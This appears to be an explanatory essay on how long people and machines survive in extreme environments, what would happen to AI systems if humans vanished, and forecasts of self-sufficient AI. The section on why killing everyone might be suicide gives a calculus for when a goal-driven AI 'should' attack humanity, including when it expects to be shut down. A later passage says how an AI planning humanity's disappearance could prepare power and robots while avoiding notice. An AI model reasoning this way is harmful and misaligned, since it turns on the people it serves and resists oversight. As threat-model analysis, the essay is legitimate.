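A data centre tolerates a narrower range of temperatures than its chips do, because it depends on cooling equipment that engineers size for the local climate. When London passed 40°C on 19 July 2022, cooling systems failed at data centres that Google and Oracle were using there, and both companies had to shut equipment down. The heat also killed some people, but most Londoners were only uncomfortable.

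The surface of Venus is about 460°C, with some 90 times Earth's air pressure, and a person would die there almost at once. The Soviet lander Venera 13 lasted 127 minutes there in 1982 because it was insulated and had been cooled before the descent. NASA engineers have since run silicon carbide circuits for more than 21 days in a chamber with Venus-like conditions. But those circuits were very simple, while Nvidia's B200 AI chip has 208 billion transistors. Hardware that could run a large model in that heat is still a long way off.

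Cold mainly harms the parts around the chip. Batteries freeze, lubricants stiffen, and solder joints crack because metal and circuit board shrink by different amounts. The lunar night lasts two weeks and reaches about −170°C, and India's Chandrayaan-3 lander did not restart after its first one in 2023. The Mars rover Opportunity survived the nights there with the help of electric heaters and eight pellets of plutonium that each gave off about a watt of heat.

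People can live in extreme cold if they have fuel. A crew was living at Vostok, a Soviet station in Antarctica, when thermometers there recorded −89.2°C on 21 July 1983. The American station at the South Pole normally goes about eight months each winter without a delivery, and its crew depends on stored diesel and food. A data centre there would also depend on the diesel, though it could do without most of the refrigeration that data centres usually need.

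Dust ended the Mars rover Opportunity's mission. In June 2018 a storm darkened the sky over most of the planet, and the daily output of the rover's solar panels fell from about 645 watt-hours to 22 on the last day it made contact. NASA tried for eight months to reach it. Curiosity kept driving through the same storm because its plutonium generator needs no sunlight. Dust can also scar people's lungs, but that usually takes years, and a person can wipe a solar panel clean in a minute.

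### Microsoft's data centre on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick is the best evidence on how computers fare when no technician can reach them. In June 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel cylinder, 12.2 metres long, to the seabed 36 metres down off Orkney in Scotland. It held 864 ordinary servers in dry nitrogen at normal air pressure. The Orkney grid supplied up to 240 kilowatts, and the sea provided cooling. Microsoft planned to run the servers for up to five years without maintenance, and raised the cylinder in July 2020.

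DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives results for 855 of the underwater servers, which ran unattended for 25 months and eight days. Six of them (0.7%) failed, compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in a normal data centre, where the failure rate was about eight times as high. With so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24, but chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

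Microsoft suspected that the servers failed less often because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and because nobody was there to bump into them. Steady temperatures may also have helped. If the absence of people did help, that weakens the objection that computers need people close at hand, because the people who make repairs also cause some of the faults. Microsoft's staff repaired nothing in the cylinder. They took failed servers offline and left the rest running, which loses little capacity when 99% still work.

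The result is weaker evidence for AI systems. The average server in the cylinder had a power budget of about 280 watts, and a server with eight B200s draws about fifty times that. Natick also tested the early years of a computer's life, since Microsoft expected to replace everything after about five years. Nobody expects fans, power supplies and disks to last two centuries, but half the servers would still be running then if they kept failing at 0.3% a year. And the electricity came from land, where people maintained the turbines and the grid.

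A person holding their breath can stay on the seabed for a few minutes. The crew of a nuclear submarine, which makes oxygen and fresh water from the sea, can stay under until the food runs out, typically after about 90 days. The machines with the best record in deep water are the amplifiers on submarine telephone and internet cables. Manufacturers design them to work for 25 years under thousands of metres of water. They get their power from the shore.

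Microsoft has built no more undersea data centres since Project Natick. The head of its data-centre division told DCD that the project had worked and that the company would apply what it had learned elsewhere. Experts quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the idea had never been practical for businesses. The Chinese company Highlander has since installed a commercial undersea data centre off Hainan.

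### Data centres in orbit

Several companies now want to put AI chips in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and construction faces no local opposition. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched the first data-centre GPU into orbit in November 2025, an Nvidia H100 on a 60-kilogram satellite. Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026) reports that the company trained a language model in orbit on Shakespeare's works. Starcloud's chief executive says the satellite has performed better than hoped.

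Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four TPUs, for a test that should last a year. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). By the end of the month the satellite had run Google's Gemma 4 model and sent back a haiku. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite generates up to a kilowatt, can operate only one TPU at a time and has to stop after about 20 minutes.

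Space is cold, but a vacuum is a very good insulator. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which for an ideal surface is

P = A × σ × T⁴,

where P is the power radiated in watts, A the area in square metres, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 kelvin (97°C), about as hot as a chip can safely run, each square metre sheds about 1,060 watts. A satellite that uses 100 kilowatts would need about 94 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel of 47 square metres with two working faces. Real radiators need to be larger, because they run cooler than the chips and absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth.

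SpaceX plans to do this on a much larger scale. The first model of its Starmind satellite would carry about 72 Nvidia chips and a liquid radiator of 1,700 square feet (158 square metres), according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. By van Berkel's formula, one face of that size at 370 kelvin would shed about 168 kilowatts, slightly less than the planned 175, but two working faces would shed about 335. So the heat problem looks solvable, though the radiator would add weight. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that American regulators have approved a million of these satellites and that SpaceX expects to launch the first in 2027. It also reports that Nvidia has designed a server rack for them with better radiation tolerance and automatic recovery from bit flips.

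Repair is a harder problem. Technicians on Earth replace failed TPUs by hand, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call impracticable in space. The simplest solution they propose is to launch with spares already installed. That should work for a few years. If 2.5% to 9% of accelerators failed permanently each year, the range implied by Meta's training run, between 62% and 88% would still work after five years.

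*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat and available energy limited how much of its computer a Chinese research satellite could use. In another orbital test, the hardware kept overheating mid-task, so the software had to save its progress and resume later. The researchers also sent software updates to a satellite from the ground without errors.

Even if all its chips survived, a satellite in low orbit would have a limited life. Thin air slows it down, and when its fuel runs out it eventually falls and burns up. Van Berkel gives a design life of about five years. At that rate SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 satellites a year to keep a million in orbit. Orbital data centres wouldn't need the electricity grid and would be out of reach of the weather and most attackers on the ground, but they would depend more on factories and rockets than a data centre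 in Iowa does.

Some of these plans may never be carried out. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos, who owns a rival rocket company, expects no cost advantage over ground sites for up to 20 years. Van Berkel thinks running trained models in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive, because laser links between satellites carry far less data than the cabling inside a building.

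### Solar storms

A severe solar storm harms machines much more than people. The Sun throws out a cloud of charged gas, which reaches Earth in one to three days and disturbs the planet's magnetic field. The changing field drives slowly varying currents through long conductors such as power lines. These currents can overheat transformers, which are built for alternating current, or make the grid's voltage collapse. People on the ground feel nothing, because the atmosphere blocks the radiation and a human body is far too short to pick up a noticeable current.

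In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm shut down the grid in the Canadian province of Quebec in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for nine hours. In February 2022 a much weaker storm heated the upper atmosphere and thickened the air at the low altitude where SpaceX had just launched 49 Starlink satellites. The extra drag brought down 38 of them. The storm of September 1859, the strongest on record, set telegraph equipment on fire.

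Experts disagree about what a solar storm like the one in 1859 would do to power grids now. Lloyd's, the insurance market, estimated in 2013 that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for 16 days to two years, because large transformers take a long time to replace. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that the storm was more likely to cause a voltage collapse than to destroy large numbers of transformers. A grid can recover from a voltage collapse in hours or days.

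On the pessimistic estimate, data centres would be in trouble first, because most keep only enough diesel for one to three days. People would be short of clean water, refrigeration and medicine, and many could die in a blackout that lasted months, but a healthy person with a well and a vegetable garden would not need grid power. The storm itself is dangerous to astronauts. A burst of solar particles in August 1972, between two Apollo missions, could have made an astronaut walking on the Moon seriously ill.

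### Who lasts longer where

The figures below assume no deliveries. The table includes a note wherever a machine drew power from an outside source or engineers corrected its faults by radio.

| Environment | Person | Machine | Lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Minutes, or about 8 hours in a spacesuit | 49 years so far for Voyager, with a ground crew. About 5 years for an AI satellite in low orbit, by design | Machine |
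| Surface of Mars | About 8 hours in a spacesuit. In a shelter, until stores run out, at about 5 kg a day without recycling | 14 years for Opportunity, with a ground crew | Machine |
| Damaged reactor, 500 sieverts an hour | About 30 seconds to a half-lethal dose | About 2 hours for the clearing robot's cameras | Machine |
| Surface of Venus | Seconds | 127 minutes for Venera 13 | Machine |
| Seabed at 36 metres | Minutes, or about 90 days in a nuclear submarine | At least 25 months for Natick, with power from land | Machine, while the power lasts |
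| Hot desert, no water | About 2 days | Years for a small solar-powered device. Minutes for a data centre whose cooling fails | Depends on the machine |
| Antarctic winter | About 8 months, with stored food and fuel | About as long for a data centre with the same fuel store, if it uses no more power than the station | Neither, clearly |
| Ground level after a severe solar storm, with the grid down | Days without water, weeks without food, indefinitely with a well and a farm | 1 to 3 days for a data centre on stored diesel | Person |

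## What would happen to AI systems if humans disappeared today?

If every human vanished today but left everything else in place, with the power stations running and the data centres switched on, nearly all AI systems would probably stop within a few days. Even remote machines have relied on outside support. Voyager has a ground crew, and the servers on the seabed off Orkney got their power from land. The main disagreement is over whether any AI systems could start again.

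Most of the timings below are estimates, because nobody can run this experiment. The documented parts come from blackouts and accidents in which skilled people were present and trying to help.

### The first day

Grid operators have to keep generation and consumption matched from second to second. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texans turned up their heating just as the cold was shutting down power plants. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how operators had to disconnect customers to reduce demand. The grid operator later said Texas had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a total collapse.

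With nobody at work, the first problem would be fuel for power plants. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, a power-plant engineer who had spent many months in control rooms around the world, estimated how long each type of North American plant would run unattended.

| Type of plant | Estimated time unattended | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Bulldozers no longer feed the conveyor, and nobody answers the critical alarms that come every 1 to 3 hours |
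| Gas, simple turbine | 1 to 3 days | The pipeline loses pressure |
| Gas, with a steam stage | 1 to 2 days | More moving parts and controls |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | Equipment failure |

The figure for simple gas turbines has some direct support, since Una worked at a plant where they ran for three days at a time with almost no attention. The other figures are informed guesses.

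The grid would fail before its most durable plants did. When one plant shuts down, the voltage drops on nearby lines, and protective devices disconnect further sections. In August 2003, a cascade like this shut down more than 265 North American power plants within a few hours, even though operators were trying to stop it. Una guesses that an abandoned grid would have scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day.

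Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote, and supplies about a sixth now. Gas, wind and solar have replaced much of it and need less attention, so the power might stay on somewhat longer today. But someone or something would still have to balance the grid. Alan Weisman, who wrote a book about a world without people, told Scientific American that the power would be one of the first things to fail, and that New York would start flooding within 48 hours because the subway's pumps would stop.

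Most AI systems, such as chatbots, would have little to do on the first day because nobody would be sending them requests. Training runs and automated agents would continue until they needed a repair or human approval, or until the power failed.

### Backup power and cooling

When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre running for the several minutes it takes to start its diesel generators, which have enough fuel for one to three days. National Geographic reports that emergency generators at places such as hospitals and military bases have a 40% failure rate, and that most would run for no more than a day or two without someone to check the oil and refill the tank. Data centres test their generators often, so theirs should be more reliable, but they also need fuel deliveries. Some new AI data centres have their own gas turbines, which would run only until the pipeline lost pressure.

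Cooling might fail before the fuel runs out. Many data centres take water from the local supply, and the pumps that deliver it run on electricity. Without cooling, a rack of accelerators overheats within minutes, and the chips shut down to prevent damage. The AI systems would stop, but most of the hardware would be intact, which matters for the argument about salvage below.

Nuclear plants would do more lasting harm. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and most designs need powered pumps to cool it. Three reactors at Fukushima melted down within days of losing their pumps. Weisman estimated in NPR's *Imagining a World Without Humans* (2007) that every nuclear plant on Earth would fail or melt down within a year. Many would probably melt down within weeks, when the pumps' backup generators ran out of fuel.

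### Dams, solar panels and ageing chips

A full reservoir can hold months of energy, but a hydroelectric plant could stop generating electricity before the water runs out. A generator that suddenly loses its customers has to shut down or slow down, and staff normally restart it. During the 2003 blackout, operators in western New York kept a section of the grid running with nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply, and it later helped restart the rest. Una doubts that this section would have kept running without them, and would be surprised if more than a few abandoned sites still had power after a week.

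Power could last much longer with preparation. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators had time to cut off cities and isolate the most useful plants. Coal stocks of 45 to 60 days could then last six months or more at reduced output, nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year, and dams could run until an essential part broke. An AI system that already controlled the switches could try the same thing, with data centres as almost the only remaining customers, but it would still need a way to drive the bulldozers at the coal plants.

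Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, but most rooftop systems switch off when the grid does, to protect people repairing the lines. A microgrid, a small local power network with its own batteries and controls, can keep running when the grid fails. National Geographic estimates that a good one could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. An AI system on a server connected to a microgrid is the most likely to still be running after the first month.

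After that, the chips would start to wear out. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that GPUs last about 5 to 7 years. Data from Meta's training run suggests somewhat longer lives. It implies yearly failure rates of 2.5% to 9%, so half the accelerators would be gone after about 27 years at the lower rate and 7 at the higher one. Both figures assume that old chips fail no faster than new ones, and nobody has tracked AI accelerators for long enough to check.

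Chips that are switched off should last longer if the building stays dry, but the files on them may not. Industry standards require a heavily used flash drive to keep its data without power for only three months to a year, depending on the type. Many drives would keep their data much longer, as would hard disks and tapes, but an unpowered data centre is a poor long-term archive for a model's weights.

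### How people make new chips

Replacing a worn-out accelerator requires an advanced chip factory, or fab. A large fab uses as much electricity as a small city and millions of litres of purified water a day. The *Annual Report 2025* of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print patterns on chips, describes chipmaking as a process of hundreds of steps that can take up to six months. The fab deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, bakes and develops it, etches away the exposed material and strips off the coating. Sometimes it also fires ions into the silicon to adjust its electrical properties. It then repeats the process for the next layer.

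The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin up to 60,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that emits the light. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors that have more than 100 layers, as ASML explains on its website. One machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million.

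ASML says it has 5,100 suppliers, and many parts have only one supplier. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the sole supplier of the mirrors and other optics, and ASML warns investors that it could not stay in business if Zeiss stopped production for long. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML can increase output only gradually, largely because it depends on Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf.

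Chip factories are also concentrated in a few places. The OECD reports that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90% of the world's capacity for processing wafers, and that ten companies have about half. For the most advanced chips, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* puts Taiwan's share above 90%. No country handles every stage of production. The United States has 47% of the market for chipmaking equipment but only 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). An AI system that inherited one country's factories would therefore need working ships or aircraft to bring in supplies from elsewhere, or would have to build the missing industries itself.

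A sudden shutdown also harms a fab. The 2021 Texas storm forced Samsung to shut its Austin fab, and the company took more than a month to restore normal production, even with its trained staff available.

### The skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and perhaps could not. Hunt (2022), in *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, estimates that a processor fab needs about 3,000 workers and that new graduates need years of training from experienced engineers. While preparing to open its Arizona factory, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months (AmCham Taiwan, *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab*, 2022).

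A company can lose knowledge of how its own machines work. ASML has been trying to keep a lithography system it introduced in the early 1990s running until at least 2035, and says one difficulty is that knowledge is lost as experienced engineers retire. Its staff have had to recover old documents and reverse-engineer the company's own product. Still, about 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are in use, so the machines can last for decades if someone maintains them.

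China's attempt to copy EUV technology is the closest thing to a real test of whether it could be rebuilt. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret six-year programme with thousands of engineers, including ASML veterans working under false names. The programme salvaged parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk.

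By early 2025 the team had a prototype that filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had made no working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for those, and told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. A later Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, still puts the EUV machine years from production, though China has started making its own version of an older, less precise type.

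### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful AI could look as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. It argues that if everyone died today, the AI would lose the people who run the grid and make its chips, so "murdering all humans is suicide" for it.

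There are four objections, and AI Impacts answers each of them:

- **The AI could work out how to do everything itself.** Perhaps, but it could not be confident without practice. Even robots with perfect hands would not settle the matter, because most people have such hands and still can't run a fab.
- **It could practise first.** People would notice. Whether an AI is hiding its goals is hard to tell, but whether it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid is much easier.
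- **It could enslave or persuade the experts until it had learned their skills.** It would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries, which is harder than winning over a chosen few.
- **It might not care about surviving.** Then the argument fails, but so does much of the reason to expect an attack. An AI without long-term goals has less use for power and resources. AI Impacts grants that murder-suicide happens among humans and that people should take the possibility seriously.

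The argument is strong against a sudden attack by today's systems but weaker as a general rule, because humans might switch off an AI that waits, or build a rival. Let *p* be the AI's chance of surviving and reaching its goals after killing everyone, and *q* its chance of reaching them if it waits. If it cares only about those goals, it should attack when *p* is greater than *q*. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 50%, it should wait, but if it expected people to shut it down next week, *q* might fall below 5%, and then it should attack. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think *p* is low at present but says much less about *q*.

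A reader objected in a comment that the essay doesn't consider the problem from the AI's side. The reader wrote that someone who seriously wanted to solve these difficulties would find obvious ways to reduce many of them.

### Fix on minds and bodies

The political economist Blair Fix argues more broadly on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, that evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, and that most of this competence is unconscious. Every human body digests food, for example, though nobody can explain each reaction. Fix argues that machines have no such ability, since people design their "metabolism" and supply their power. If people stopped repairing ChatGPT's servers and cut the electricity, Fix estimates it would last "a few seconds at best".

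He doubts that engineers could ever design the missing competence. Matter can fall apart in countless ways but sustain itself in very few, and only billions of years of trial and error have found those few. He concludes that an AI without a self-sustaining and self-replicating body poses an existential risk of "precisely zero".

Fix is right about present machines, though his estimate of a few seconds applies only if somebody cuts the power. His argument about future machines is weaker. An AI system would need a group of machines that could repair and replace each other, much as people maintain a power grid that can't repair itself. It would not need a single robot that heals and reproduces like an animal. People engineered modern industry in about two centuries, but they did it with hands and eyes that had evolved. Much therefore depends on how hard hands and eyes are to copy, and robots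 already do some of the work. His "zero" doesn't follow either, because an AI that couldn't outlive humanity might still kill a great many people before it stopped working.

### Starting again from salvage

People who take the danger more seriously have a reply to both arguments. Suppose again that everyone drops dead, but one AI, about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel and can operate two robots. It would keep running when the grid failed. The robots could go from house to house collecting computers and solar panels, and each working set would run another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from car parts and whatever else they found.

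On this view, the AI would not need a chip factory for many years because the world would be full of unused chips. It could make them last well beyond their normal life by running them cool and keeping the dust off. Its robots could be clumsy at first. Students have built remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Rebuilding would be slow, but with no humans left, the only deadline would be the wear on the equipment.

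The reply also challenges the comparison with today's chip industry. Companies have designed their supply chains to make huge numbers of chips cheaply, but an AI that needed only a few chips, whatever the cost, could use simpler methods. Electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern with a beam of electrons, can produce finer details than EUV light. The machines are far easier to build but extremely slow, so an AI could compensate by filling warehouses with them.

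A rough calculation shows what that would mean. Assume a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a beam current of 10 nanoamps and a pattern that covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of 707 square centimetres:

0.0001 C/cm² × 707 cm² × 0.5 ÷ 0.00000001 A ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days.

ASML's current EUV machines print a layer on a wafer in about 16 seconds. If an advanced chip had 20 layers this fine, one electron-beam machine would need more than two years to print them on a single wafer. A thousand machines would finish about 450 wafers a year, enough for some 27,000 large chips if none had defects. That is tiny by commercial standards but might sustain a small population of AI systems. They would still have to reproduce the other steps of chipmaking and make the pure silicon and chemicals those steps require.

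Sceptics reply that a robot made from scrap would be less precise than the one that built it, and that the work would wear out the builder. The robots might then break down before they could make their first new chip.

### What decides whether the machines recover

The first condition is power that does not depend on the grid. Some sceptics accept that a capable AI with its own solar supply could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. The five B200 accelerators that could hold the largest Llama 3 model would draw about 9 kilowatts, not counting cooling. In southern Spain, supplying that much power would take about 225 square metres of panels, roughly the area of a shop roof, and more in winter. It would also take the batteries of about two electric cars to get through a long night. A few robots with tools could easily install a system of this size.

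The second is what the robots can build before they break. Let *R* be the average number of equally good robots that each one builds in its working life. After ten generations, ten robots would become 62 if *R* were 1.2, but only one would be left if *R* were 0.8. Nobody has measured *R* for robots working from scrap, and it is almost certainly below 1 today. The size of the starting group matters too, because an accident that would destroy two robots would hardly affect a thousand in a factory.

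Another factor is how much computing each robot requires. If one accelerator can operate a robot, existing chips could run millions of them. If each robot needs thousands of accelerators, the AI might run short of chips before it could make new ones.

The last condition is that an AI has enough time to make new chips before too many of its existing ones fail. ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype to commercial chips, and half the existing accelerators might fail within 7 to 27 years. Unlike ASML and the Chinese programme, an AI would start with complete EUV machines in the fabs, and perhaps the drawings on ASML's computers. But it would lack the veterans who made the Chinese prototype possible, so it would have to relearn by trial and error what they knew. It could settle for older, coarser chips, which are much easier to make but would run the same model more slowly and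 use more power.

Today's AI systems fail the first two conditions. Almost all of them run in large data centres connected to the grid, and they control few robots that could leave the building. If humans vanished without warning, the AI would have perhaps a day or two to find an independent power supply and robots. An AI that planned the disappearance could arrange both in advance, and a solar-powered server with a workshop full of robots would attract far less attention than a secret chip industry. This weakens AI Impacts' second answer. The plan would still be a gamble, because the AI could not test whether it could rebuild an industry without humans until they were gone.

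### Humans after a lasting loss of electricity

The fair comparison is with humans who permanently lose the grid. Alexandra von Meier, an electric-grid researcher quoted by National Geographic, considers the loss of drinking water the most immediate threat to life in a widespread blackout. In 2011, San Diego's sewage pumps backed up after less than 12 hours without power.

Food would become the larger problem, because modern farms depend on diesel, synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. Jessica Moersdorf, David Denkenberger and colleagues, some of them from ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters, estimated the effect in 2024. They modelled how a worldwide loss of infrastructure would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the model, yields fell by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, and by 35% to 48% once those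 ran out. Some regions of Europe, Asia and the Americas lost up to 75%. Most African countries lost less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

A harvest half the present size could in principle feed well over half the present population, since a large share of today's crops goes to animals and fuel. Getting the food to people would be harder, because most grain grows far from cities and the trucks, trains and ships that carry it need fuel. Without preparation, hunger and disease could kill billions.

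The human species would still very probably survive. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity now, and about a billion were alive in 1800, before anyone had a power grid or synthetic fertiliser. Even if nine in ten people died, more than 800 million would remain, about the world's population around 1750. Many survivors would lack the skills, seeds and animals that people had then, but smallholders in many countries already grow food by hand and could teach the others.

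## Could AI systems come to run without humans, and how soon?

AI systems can't keep themselves running without people today. Forecasts of when that might change range from within five years to never. Most of the disagreement is about robots and factories. Even the leading sceptic in the debate below would not be surprised if the software were capable enough within ten years.

### What a self-sufficient AI population would have to do

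Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting target in January 2026. She was tired of arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived and wanted a milestone that people could picture. An AI population would reach it if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. To do that, the AI systems would have to:

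- repair and eventually replace chips, cooling equipment and buildings as they wear out
- run the power supply, and build more of it
- mine raw materials, including the very pure quartz that chipmaking requires
- turn the quartz into silicon wafers and the wafers into chips
- make the robots that do this work
- find substitutes when a fuel or material runs short, and cope with pollution, heat and solar storms

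At first the AI population could grow through software alone, because smaller models would let more copies run on the same chips. Eventually the models could not shrink any further, and more growth would require more hardware. AI systems that ran on salvaged chips for a few decades would not meet the definition unless they learned to make new ones in that time.

The milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run a power station through robots, but if humans were still running it when they died out, the robots might never have been built. Cotra thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

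She thinks a self-sufficient population of machines might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. By that estimate, if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the machines would probably carry on for centuries. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, humans do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody knows whether the machines could keep running without human help.

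### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee's main reason is that he has seen physical technology take longer than he and others expected. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they required no great invention. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo now has working driverless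 cars, but he expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless. Even after somebody builds a prototype humanoid robot with every ability it needs, he would allow another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

The comparison between delivery robots and chip factories has limits. A delivery robot competes with a cheap human courier and shares the pavement with the public, while a chip factory is closed to the public and makes some of the most valuable goods in the world. AI companies would spend far more to remove a bottleneck in chip production than anyone would spend on food delivery. But the supply chain also includes mines, ports and power lines, where conditions are more like those Starship faces than those at a software company.

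### Robot hands

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for them, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and a human hand has many touch sensors to help. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar.

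Cotra thinks the robots' brains are the bigger problem. One way to check is to see what machine hands can do when a human controls them. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch.

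This is good evidence that a competent mind can do a lot with poor hands, but not that the work would be quick or cheap. Binder grants that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Lee himself thinks that robots with bad hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, though existing machines might need bigger knobs. Poor hands would therefore probably delay self-sufficiency and make it more expensive, but not rule it out.

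### Durability and the number of robots

Durability is the stronger part of Lee's case. He contrasts a human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years with the right inputs, with a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The robotics industry has noticed the problem too. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* includes "Humanoids to prove reliability and efficiency".

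Whether a robot saves money depends partly on how long it lasts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. By the same calculation, a robot that wore out after six weeks would cover only its purchase price, not its electricity, computing and repairs.

Durability also determines how many robots are at work. In a steady state, the number in service equals yearly production multiplied by working life. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, 50 million would be in service. If each lasted a week, the figure would be about 190,000.

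Actual production is far lower. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months and would reach about 75 million a year by 2031 if that continued. They call the trend anomalous because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Factories made about 81,000 four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and security, and that output doubled every ten months.

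Older kinds of robot are much more common but are spreading slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). That brought the number in operation to a record 5 million, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China alone has around 2 million. People still greatly outnumber robots even in heavily automated regions. Western Europe had a record 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, or about one for every 37 employees, according to IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026). North America had 204 and Asia 131.

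Suppose that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and demand for them became almost unlimited. Denain and Rivière estimate that China could build new factories in 6 to 9 months, while Western countries would usually take two years or more. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, and robots with very dexterous hands could each need three times as many reducers.

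Allowing for these delays, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots.

Cotra's date is possible on these numbers, but it looks hard to meet. If production was 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then grew by half each year, factories would build about 130 million humanoids by the end of 2035. That would reach the lower end of Lee's range if most of the early ones still worked. But robots that can do most manual jobs would also have to exist by the end of 2027. That deadline would be later if Cotra is right that a reasonably sized AI civilisation needs only millions of bodies, and many of those could be cranes, trucks and factory arms.

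### Chip plants, profit and unwritten skill

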